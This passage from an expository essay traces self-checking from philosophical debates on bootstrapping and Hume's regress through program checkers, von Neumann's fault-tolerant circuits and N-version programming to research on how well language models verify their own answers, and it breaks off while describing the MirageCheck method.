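Matthias Steup argues in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* that if circularity were always vicious, nobody could argue convincingly for the reliability of anything, including a car. A driver's evidence that the car starts every morning comes from memory and the senses, and their reliability would need its own defence. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, also oppose Weisberg's general ban and argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the objection to reliabilism.

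These replies are strong for perception as a whole but much weaker for the gauge. Roxanne can use a dipstick, which depends on her eyesight but not on the gauge. The senses can also produce evidence against themselves, as when a stick in water looks bent but feels straight. Someone whose senses have passed many such comparisons has learned something, because the senses could have failed them, whereas Roxanne's comparison of the gauge with its own reading could not have failed.

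### Investigations that cannot lose

Titelbaum turns this last thought into a definition. An investigation of a claim is a "no-lose investigation" if three conditions hold:

- At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
- The investigator knows in advance that the investigation will not justify believing that the claim is false.
- The investigator knows in advance that, if the claim is true, the investigation will justify believing it.

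Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification cannot allow such investigations, except in some special cases, such as those involving memory loss. Roxanne's procedure becomes such an investigation if reliabilism is true and she knows that it is. If the gauge is reliable, she will end with a justified belief that it is, and if it is unreliable, she will find no evidence of that.

A story about a king shows why this is objectionable. The King of England has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a great seducer. To settle the matter, the King orders Giacomo to tell the court about his conquests. Giacomo must tell true tales if the rumour is true and, on pain of death, invent convincing ones if it is false. Every tale he tells happens to be true. It would be absurd to say that the King has good reason to believe the rumour as a result, since he ordered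 the favourable evidence and would have heard something equally persuasive either way.

The definition depends on what the investigator knows beforehand. If there is oil beneath a prospector, drilling there is bound to find it, but for all the prospector knows it may find nothing, so drilling is a proper test. Vogel had considered the objection that Roxanne's procedure could have had only one result and rejected it with a counterexample. The process by which people know that they are conscious can never give the result "unconscious", yet it is surely reliable. Titelbaum answers that anyone able to use this process already has justification for believing that they are conscious, so the first condition fails.

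In terms of probability, a no-lose investigation is impossible. Before a check, the probability of a claim must equal the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(R) = P(E) × P(R | E) + P(not E) × P(R | not E).

A check that can raise confidence in a claim must also be able to lower it. Suppose the claim has a 50% probability of being true and the check has an even chance of passing. If a pass would raise the probability to 80%, a failure must lower it to 20%.

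Reliabilists can resist this because they define justification by the process that produces a belief, and Roxanne may be unable to tell whether that process is reliable. Titelbaum examines what follows if people can instead always tell when they lack justification for a belief. If Roxanne finished her investigation without justification for believing the gauge is reliable, she could reason that a reliable gauge would have given her justification, and conclude that hers is unreliable. The second condition rules this out, so she must end up with justification whether or not the gauge is reliable. Since she can work this out in advance, she already has justification at the start, which contradicts the first condition.

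A theory can avoid no-lose investigations by making a lack of justification always detectable, rejecting closure, granting some reliability without evidence as Wright does, or denying that anyone has justification for anything. A reliabilist who does none of these is committed to approving Roxanne's reasoning. Some reliabilists may accept this to avoid scepticism. Titelbaum finds it much harder to accept once the no-lose structure is clear, because the idea that a test must carry some risk is far older than the debate about bootstrapping.

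### Hume's regress

Roxanne gains confidence from checks that should give her none. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that honest self-checking eventually destroys all confidence.

Hume starts with mathematics, where the rules are certain but people make mistakes when they apply them. Anyone who completes a calculation should therefore consider how often their reasoning has gone wrong before, which makes the result only probable. This estimate of their own record comes from the same fallible mind, so it needs correcting too, and so does every correction after it, without end. Hume holds that each review weakens the original belief, even when it supports that belief, until none of it is left.

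If every review leaves 99% of the previous confidence, the confidence falls towards zero, as the chance of success does in LeCun's argument about long outputs. But it can stay above zero if the reductions shrink quickly enough. If the first review removes 1% of the confidence, the next 0.01%, the next 0.0001% and so on, about 98.99% remains however many reviews follow. This contradicts Hume's assumption that no finite quantity can survive infinitely many reductions.

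There is also a mistake in treating doubt about a judgement as if it always counted against the judgement. Suppose an accountant thinks a sum has a 90% chance of being right, and thinks this estimate has a 90% chance of being sound. Multiplying the two gives 81%, but that leaves out the cases in which the estimate is unsound and the sum is right anyway. The full calculation is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × q,

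where q is the probability that the sum is right if the estimate is unsound. The accountant may have been too confident or too modest. With q = 0.5 the result is 86%, with q = 0.9 it stays at 90%, and with q = 0.97 it rises to 90.7%.

A defender of Hume could set q = 0.5 at every level. After n reviews the probability is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9^n, which falls towards 50%. For a question with two possible answers, 50% is complete suspense of judgement, which is how Hume describes the end of the regress. So the missing term does not rescue belief on its own, but it shows that Hume needs a reason why every further review should find the previous one too confident. He says only that each review rests on probability, which is compatible with an error in either direction.

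Hume also describes reviews that raise confidence. A mathematician grows surer of a proof each time he runs through it, and surer still when his friends and then the learned world approve it. Merchants structure their accounts to help guard against errors. In these cases the reviewer returns to the calculation and gets new evidence, whereas in the regress he only reflects on his own fallibility.

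Suppose the accountant's sum has a 90% chance of being right, and adding the column again confirms a correct total 95% of the time and a wrong total 20% of the time. If the second addition agrees, the probability that the sum is right rises to 97.7%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 36%. The two additions agree 87.5% of the time, so the average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each result occurs, is still 90%. The second addition helps less if the accountant tends to repeat the same mistake, such as misreading a badly written 7 as a 1.

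Hume's series of reviews is the opposite of a no-lose investigation because it can only lower confidence, and the same equation rules out both. Someone who knows that the next review will lower their confidence whatever it finds should lower it now, and then has no reason to expect another fall. Hume's first correction is still sound for someone who has never considered their own mistakes, but it doesn't follow that the correction must repeat forever.

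Later philosophers were mostly unimpressed by the regress. Owen's *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove, who called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Reid also criticised it severely, but agreed with Hume that reasoning can't be used to defend reason. Hume did not expect the argument to make anyone lose their beliefs. He thought that after the second or third review, the reasoning becomes strained and has little influence on the mind, so people go on believing as before. He took this as evidence that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning. This claim is about psychology and doesn't settle how much confidence a person ought to have.

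### Peirce, Laudan and the missing replacement

The American philosopher C. S. Peirce (1839–1914) defended self-checking over a longer period. He claimed that inquiry corrects itself, because people who keep applying a sound method will eventually discover and correct the errors it first led them to. If so, a method may deserve trust even though any particular result may be wrong.

The claim is most convincing for estimates of a proportion. Suppose 30% of a ship's grain is spoiled and an inspector examines grains at random. With 100 grains, the estimate is typically off by about 4.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about 0.46. The inspector doesn't need to know that the first estimate was wrong, because continuing to sample corrects it. Peirce recognised that the sampling has to be fair. If the inspector takes grain only from the top of the hold, where 20% is spoiled, more sampling will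 bring the estimate closer to 20%.

Larry Laudan objected in a 1973 essay, *Peirce and the Trivialization of the Self-Correcting Thesis*, that this success does not extend to science in general. He separated two claims that people conflate when they call a method "self-correcting", namely that it will eventually show a false theory to be false and that it will supply a replacement closer to the truth. When the inspector estimates a proportion, the new sample does both, since it shows that the old figure was off and provides a better one. An experiment that refutes a theory of gravity or disease does not provide a new theory. In Laudan's view, Peirce had justified self-correction for a narrow kind of inference and left the more important kinds without an argument.

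The orbit of Mercury illustrates the difference. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. He proposed the first explanation, an unseen planet close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915. For 56 years, astronomers had known that something was wrong but not how to correct it.

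Detecting errors is enough when someone can list all the possible answers. A person who tries every code on a lock with 1,000 combinations will open it, because the lock rejects each wrong code and the right one is on the list. Scientists have no such list of theories. Peirce answered that people have some natural instinct for guessing the right explanation, so they guess it sooner than they would by chance. That may be true, but it is a claim about the people guessing, and a reliable test of their guesses would not establish it. The optimistic argument for resampling contains a similar assumption, that every new attempt has some fixed chance of being correct.

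## Program checkers and majority circuits: reliable results from unreliable parts

Starting in the late 1980s, computer scientists proved that, for certain mathematical problems, a faulty program can help check and even correct its own answers.

### A cheap test of a matrix product

When a program multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C, checking C by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications, and rerunning the program would repeat its bugs. In 1979 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quicker test, which Raskhodnikova (2022) describes in the lecture slides *Randomness in Computing*. The checker picks a random vector r, for example of zeros and ones, computes A(Br), and compares it with Cr. The three matrix-by-vector products take about 3n² multiplications, which for n = 1,000 is 3 million instead of a billion.

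The two results always agree if C is correct, and agree with probability at most 1/2 if C is wrong. When C is wrong, the matrix AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in column j. Whatever the other entries of r are, changing the j-th from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can agree for at most one of these two values.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the program returns 51 instead of 50, the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss the error, while (0, 1) and (1, 1) reveal it.

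Each repetition uses a fresh random vector, so k repetitions accept a wrong product with probability at most 1/2^k, as the University of Washington's *Randomized Algorithms and Probabilistic Analysis* shows. Twenty repetitions bring the false accept rate below one in a million, and the check never rejects a correct product.

This bound holds for every wrong C, whatever bug produced it. The test therefore avoids correlated errors, as long as the program returns C before anyone draws r.

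### Checking a program by running it again

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such tests, in which the checker may also run the suspect program on other inputs. Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof*, give the definition. Let P be a program that should compute the function f, and let x be the input of interest. A checker must meet two conditions:

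- If P is correct on every input, the checker passes it with probability at least 2/3.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker fails it with probability at least 2/3.

The probabilities come only from the checker's own random choices, so they hold for every x and every P. Repeating the check and taking the majority verdict makes both error rates as small as desired. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the definition allows either verdict.

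*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) adds the requirement that such a test, not counting its calls to P, should run faster than any correct program for f. This keeps the test from simply computing f a second time, perhaps with the same mistake.

Wikipedia's *Graph isomorphism problem* mentions a well-known example involving graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs G and H are isomorphic if renaming the points of G turns it into H. If P answers that they are isomorphic, the checker uses further runs of P to work out the renaming one point at a time, then tests the renaming directly.

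If P outputs that G and H are not isomorphic, the checker tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles the names of its points, and runs P on G and the shuffled graph. If P was right, it should output "isomorphic" exactly when the shuffled graph came from G. If P was wrong, G and H are isomorphic, so a shuffled G looks just like a shuffled H. P's output then matches the coin toss only half the time, and a wrong P passes 20 rounds with probability about one in a million.

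This check consults only the suspect program, P, much as Roxanne consulted only her gauge. Unlike her gauge, P can fail the check, because nothing in the input shows which answer would agree with P's first one. By Bayes' theorem, each round that P passes doubles the odds that its first answer was right.

A failed check proves that P has a bug but does not supply the right answer. Laudan found the same gap in Peirce's defence of science.

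### Correcting a program with random inputs

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld closed this gap for some functions. Their simplest method applies to linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), such as multiplication by 3. To find f(x) with a program P that is sometimes wrong, they draw a random number r and compute P(x + r) − P(r). They repeat this with new values of r and take the majority answer.

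Let f(x) = 3x in arithmetic modulo 16, where counting starts again at 0 after 15. Suppose P is right on 15 of the 16 possible inputs but always returns 0 for x = 5, where the answer should be 15. With r = 7, the method gives P(12) − P(7) = 4 − 5 = −1, which equals 15 modulo 16, so it finds f(5) without running P on 5. Only r = 0 and r = 5 give a wrong result, because each makes the method run P on 5.

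The same reasoning works for any P that errs on 1/16 of its inputs. Since r is uniformly random, x + r is too, because exactly one r produces each possible value, as MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* explains. Each call therefore errs with probability 1/16 whatever x is, and the chance that at least one of the two errs is at most 1/8. A majority of five trials goes wrong only if three or more do, which has a probability of at most

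10 × (1/8)³ × (7/8)² + 5 × (1/8)⁴ × (7/8) + (1/8)⁵ ≈ 1.6%.

| Number of trials | Error with random shifts (at most) | Error when running P on 5 itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.6% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.25% | 100% |

Running P five times on the input 5 gives a unanimous wrong vote. Voting can also increase the error rate of a program whose answers vary from run to run. If the program gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time. Voting helps with a yes-or-no question only if each vote is more likely to be right than wrong on that question. The random shift guarantees this for every x because it replaces P's error rate on x, which may be 100%, with its average error rate over all inputs. Computer scientists call this technique random self-reduction.

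Integer multiplication can be corrected similarly. The corrector splits each number at random into two parts, runs P on the four resulting pairs and adds up the products, with an adjustment for overflow. If P errs on at most 1/16 of random pairs, all four products are right with probability at least 3/4. By Warmbrand's formula, 56 rounds, or 224 calls to P, reduce the probability of error to 1%. Other versions cover modular exponentiation and the multiplication of matrices and polynomials over finite fields.

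### Testing whether the program is mostly right

The corrector works only if P errs on few inputs. A self-tester can establish this without a second, trusted program. For a linear function, it draws random x and y and tests whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). MIT's notes prove that if a fraction δ < 1/16 of pairs fail this test, P agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction 1 − 2δ of its inputs.

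This holds only if the failure rate is low. Don Coppersmith found a function that passes 7/9 of these tests even though it differs from the nearest linear function on two thirds of its inputs. It returns 0, 1 or −1 when its input leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, respectively, on division by 3.

Passing the test also doesn't show which linear function P computes. A program that multiplies by 4 instead of 3 passes every time, because its answers are consistent with each other. So the tester needs some knowledge of f that does not come from P. One version also tests whether P(z + 1) exceeds P(z) by 3. Devadas and Rubinfeld use the fact that multiplying a binary number b by 2^n only appends n zeros. They test whether P(x) + P(2^n − x) equals b × 2^n, which the tester can work out without P. About 800 rounds of their two tests are enough to catch, with probability at least 3/4, any program that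 errs on at least an eighth of its inputs. The number of rounds needed does not grow with the size of the numbers being multiplied.

### Majority gates that can fail

These proofs allow P to be faulty but assume that the checker adds, compares and counts votes perfectly. John von Neumann had already considered machines in which every part can fail in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956). He showed how quickly small errors accumulate. If a memory cell repeatedly rewrites one bit, with a 1% chance of flipping it each time, it has only a 57% chance of holding the right bit after 100 rewrites.

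Von Neumann's first remedy was to build three copies of a circuit and feed their outputs into a majority gate, which outputs the value that at least two of its three inputs carry. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. If the gate itself malfunctions with probability ε and outputs the opposite value, the result is wrong with probability

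η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The table applies this formula repeatedly to an initial error of 20%. Each stage combines three independent copies of the stage before.

| Gate error ε | Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 11.2% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 8% | 20% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 33.1% | 35.4% | 50% |

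If the initial error is below 50%, it settles at

½ × (1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

as long as ε is below 1/6. At or above 1/6, the error drifts to 50%, where the output carries no information about the right answer. With gates this poor, adding more checks makes the result worse.

The threshold of 1/6 applies to three-input majority gates, and an error rate ε below it does not guarantee that a whole computation is reliable. Von Neumann's proof for general circuits requires ε to be below 0.73%. His construction, which he called impractical, also roughly triples the number of gates for each further step, so a computation of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10^76 gates.

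Such a circuit can also never be more reliable than its last gate. Von Neumann therefore replaced each wire with a bundle of wires, so that no single gate determines the result. He read a bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carried a signal and "no" if at most 7% did. With gates that fail 0.5% of the time, an operation malfunctions about 3% of the time on bundles of 1,000 wires and about five times in a million on bundles of 5,000. For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes to run for eight hours between errors, each bundle would need about 14,000 wires.

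All of these figures assume that errors are independent. Von Neumann's design scrambles the wires between stages to keep errors from travelling together. He warned that this can fail in circuits with feedback, where an error may return to the part that made it and persist. Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment showed a similar effect in language models. Von Neumann also admitted that it was unrealistic to assume a constant failure rate across all gates and inputs.

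### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Voting among copies of one program cannot correct a bug, because every copy has it. Engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which several people or teams write programs from the same specification and the majority output is used. The method dates from 1978, but its cost largely confined it to safety-critical systems. Language models now write programs cheaply, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new experiments with the method.

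In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

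Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. That total is about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent.

Some pairs were much more closely linked than this average suggests. Program 20, from California, failed 936 times, including all 323 times that program 8, from Virginia, failed. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

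A group of three can then lose the whole benefit of voting. Programs 3 and 20 failed together in 325 cases, so a group of programs 3, 8 and 20 would have had no correct majority in at least 325 cases. That is slightly more than the total number of cases in which program 8 failed. This is an unusually bad choice of three, and any group that included two of the six flawless programs would always have had a correct majority.

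The shared faults came from similar misunderstandings. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these mistakes.

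The experiment covered one problem, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting can be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor changes to the software development process would probably not reduce joint failures much.

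Testing whether very reliable programs fail independently is also hard, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same run once in 10 billion runs on average. Confirming such a low rate would take tens of billions of tests.

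### Tasks without the necessary structure

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's corrector draws its own random inputs, so it does not depend on how programmers make mistakes. But it needs a rule for combining the answers to random questions into the answer to the original one. Multiplication has such a rule, but nobody knows one for writing a script that waits for a database, summarising a court case or planning an experiment. Rewording the request is not an adequate substitute, because the new wording usually keeps whatever made the task difficult. A model that is right on most tasks may still fail on every version of a particular task.

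Freivalds' test needs only a quick way to recognise a correct answer, and many small tasks have one. To check a sorted list, a program can confirm that the items are in order and that none has been lost or added. An agent can use such tests for parts of a larger job, such as a matrix calculation within a financial model. These tests do not show that the calculation was the right one to make. Freivalds' test confirms that C equals AB even if the user needed BA. Formal proof checkers have the same limitation, because they check a proof against the statement they receive.

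Majority voting needs outputs that a program can compare and errors that are sufficiently independent. A program can check whether two numbers match, but two good summaries can differ in every sentence, so there may be no majority to count. Even when the answers are comparable, repeated samples from one language model come from the same training and weights, so we have less reason to expect independent errors from them than from 27 students working separately.

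## Language models judging their own answers, from arithmetic to medical images

The simplest way for a language model to check an answer is to reread it and decide whether it is right. This needs no tests or tools, and it works the same way for a sum, a plan or a description of an X-ray. But the same model generates and verifies the answer, so it may make the same mistakes in both steps.

### Early gains that relied on the answer key

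In 2023, several papers reported that language models reasoned better when they reviewed and revised their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that in two of these papers, a program compared each attempt with the answer key and stopped the revisions once they matched. The model therefore never had the opportunity to change a correct answer to a wrong one. This verifier made no mistakes, but it can only be used when the correct answer is already known.

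Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the answer key. The model answered a question, wrote a review of its answer, and answered again with the review added to the prompt, for at most two rounds. The questions came from three collections: school maths problems, multiple-choice common-sense questions, and factual questions that require combining several facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

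| Model and task | First answer | Revised, answer key decides when to stop | After two reviews without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, facts | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, facts | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. Some of the gain with the key needed no reasoning. The common-sense questions have five options, so after a wrong first answer, guessing at random among the other four would find the right one within two attempts half the time. That alone would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the key.

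Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Accuracy fell much more on the common-sense questions. The wrong options in those questions often sound relevant, and a request to look for problems may push the model towards one of them.

The wording of the review prompt mattered. Llama-2's score on the maths problems fell from 62% to 36.5% after two rounds with a prompt that told it to "report any serious problems you find". GPT-4-Turbo's scores changed much less. Under three different prompts, they ended 0.5 to 3 points below those of its first answers, a difference of one to six questions out of 200. The evidence that review did harm is therefore strong for the weaker models and thin for GPT-4-Turbo, although none of the prompts improved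 GPT-4-Turbo's score. OpenAI and Meta have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones.

Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains disappeared in a fairer comparison. In one method, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems and were right 83.0% of the time after nine responses, while a simple majority vote among nine separate answers was right 88.2% of the time. In another, the model had to write a text containing a list of given words, and the review prompt explained the task better than the original prompt had. Reviewing raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and reviewing lowered it to 75.1.

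### GPT-4 compared with a program that checks the rules

GPT-4 already solved over 95% of the school maths problems, which left little room for correction. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, chose four harder tasks in which a short program can check any proposed solution:

- In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
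- In graph colouring, the player assigns colours to points so that no two connected points share a colour.
- In Blocksworld, the player plans a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with disguised names for the actions and objects.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged in a separate prompt whether it was correct. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a sound verifier checked the solutions instead. It either reported the first error it found or gave no feedback, in which case GPT-4 started over from the original question. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100.

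| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks and names the first error | Program checks up to 15 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

False rejections were the main cause of the lost accuracy. GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld, so it usually continued past a correct answer and had a worse one when the rounds ran out. In Blocksworld, the only task that improved, it rejected 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of incorrect ones.

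GPT-4's approval of a colouring was not evidence that the colouring was correct. It accepted 4% of correct colourings and 6.5% of wrong ones. If those rates held for its own first answers, of which 16% were correct, only about 11% of the answers it accepted would be correct. This estimate is rough because GPT-4 accepted only five correct colourings.

Many problems are easier for a program to check than to solve, which is often why people are optimistic about self-checking in language models. A program can check a graph colouring by looking at each connection once. GPT-4 had to check colourings by generating text, and its criticisms often mentioned connections that did not exist. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes worked out that an expression equals 24 and still marked it wrong.

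Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback matters little. The results for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld support this, but those for Blocksworld fit less well. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 60 problems when the program reported only that an answer was wrong, and 87 when the program identified the first error.

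### The self-correction blind spot

A model that does not correct an error may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have that knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by showing a model the same error in two ways. In one version, a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. A model that corrects the user but not itself must have had the necessary knowledge.

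Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5% on tests ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that let researchers write the start of a reply, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

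Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui traces the problem to the examples used to teach models to answer questions. In most collections of these examples, the typical example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections produced by reasoning models, the typical example contains many, 30 in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, its blind spot on school maths fell from 97% to 35%.

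Tsui also looked for the cause inside two of the models by averaging the difference in their internal activity between the two versions of the test. This gave a direction that represents whether the error is in the model's turn or the user's. Shifting the activity along this direction, so that the model's own error resembled a user's, made the models correct themselves more often. The word "Wait" hardly changed the activity along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

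The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted, many of which the model would never have made, so it does not mean that models overlook two thirds of the errors they could correct in practice. When models' own errors were presented as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share that models could have caught. It also suggests that models miss most of their natural errors even when the errors appear to be someone else's, perhaps because whatever misled the model the first time misleads it again.

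### Checks by the same model, its relatives and other models

If a model repeats its own mistakes, a different model should make a better verifier. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 open models and nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, mathematics and general knowledge. They measured verifier gain, which is pass reliability (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus the share of all answers that were correct before the check. If 40% of answers are correct at first and 60% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 20 points. Verifier gain predicted the real improvement well in experiments with 144 pairs of models, in which one model kept answering until the other accepted an answer or ten attempts had passed.

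Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checks by another model in the same family, such as a smaller version, and most from checks by a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems were no better at checking themselves. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that the more similar the text of two models' solutions was, the more of each other's errors the models accepted.

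Training for reasoning had a similar effect. It made Qwen models much better at solving problems and at checking answers from other model families, but they gained less from checking their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while writing an answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This explanation fits Tsui's results for reasoning models. If it is right, a second check adds little partly because the first one worked, leaving only errors the model has already missed.

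Checks were most useful for logic puzzles and mathematics, and least useful for questions of fact, where a verifier that doesn't know the answer can't recognise it either. Freivalds' test is a shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, which Lu and colleagues count among the tasks without one, but it does not help a model that checks a product by calculating it again.

A model that accepts many of its own errors may accept most errors, whoever made them. Testing whether it favours its own errors requires comparing how it judges them with how it judges similar errors by others.

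### Medical images: 71% of wrong answers accepted

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether it contains a particular abnormality. They used five collections of questions and six open models that can read images. Each model answered the questions, then judged each of its answers in a new conversation that showed it the image, the question and the "proposed answer". A separate language model with access to the reference answers decided which answers were correct, and a human expert agreed with it in 98 of 100 cases.

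On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) was about 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These two averages imply a false reject rate of about 19%. If 41% of the answers are initially correct, as in the loop experiment described below, pass reliability is about 45%.

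Tsui's blind spot cannot explain this result. The model judged the answer in the new conversation without being told that the answer was its own, and Tsui's models did best under those conditions.

To find out whether the models were lenient in general or only towards themselves, Jin and colleagues had every model judge every wrong answer from all six, without saying who had written it. They analysed the 122,364 verdicts with a statistical model that adjusted for how readily each model accepted answers and how convincing its errors were. All six were more likely to accept an error if it was their own. The odds of acceptance were between 2.32 times as high (Lingshu-7B) and 8.53 times as high (MedGemma). At those odds, a model that accepts half of comparable errors by others would accept between 70% and about 90% of its own.

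Models may favour their own errors only because they favour all their own answers, right or wrong. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. Gemma-4 alone accounted for more than half of that average, and MedGemma favoured its correct answers about as much as its errors. Models' preference for their own errors is well established, but there is much weaker evidence that it exceeds a general preference for their own answers.

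### Why a second look repeats the error

Models may go along with whatever answer they see, so Jin and colleagues tested whether they do better when they answer again without seeing their first answer. All the first answers were known to be wrong. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. In a stricter count of 1,503 cases, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct, and another 16.0% were different errors or inconclusive.

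Hiding the model's first answer keeps it from influencing the second, but the model still has the same image and question. If it mistook a shadow for a fracture the first time, it will probably do so again. Counting the second answer as another vote therefore left the accuracy of the verdicts unchanged at 63.0%.

Another possibility is that the models barely use the image when they judge. Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one from another case. The models still accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 80% of the correct ones. These results are hard to interpret because a similar image may show the same condition. In a more direct test, marking the relevant part of the image did not clearly help the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

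Giving the models a fact that settled the question did help. In one test, they judged statements about whether a marked area lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Without help, they were correct in 48% of cases. When Jin and colleagues told them the area's exact position along the relevant axis, this rose to 57%. The position along the other axis, equally accurate but irrelevant, did not help. Even 57% is a poor result for models that had the answer in the prompt, so difficulty reading the image is not their only weakness.

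### How MirageCheck tests one visible difference

Jin and colleagues built a remedy, MirageCheck, around this finding. It re-examines only the answers that the model has accepted, and uses the same model throughout. The model first answers the question again without seeing the original answer, which provides a rival. Three steps follow:

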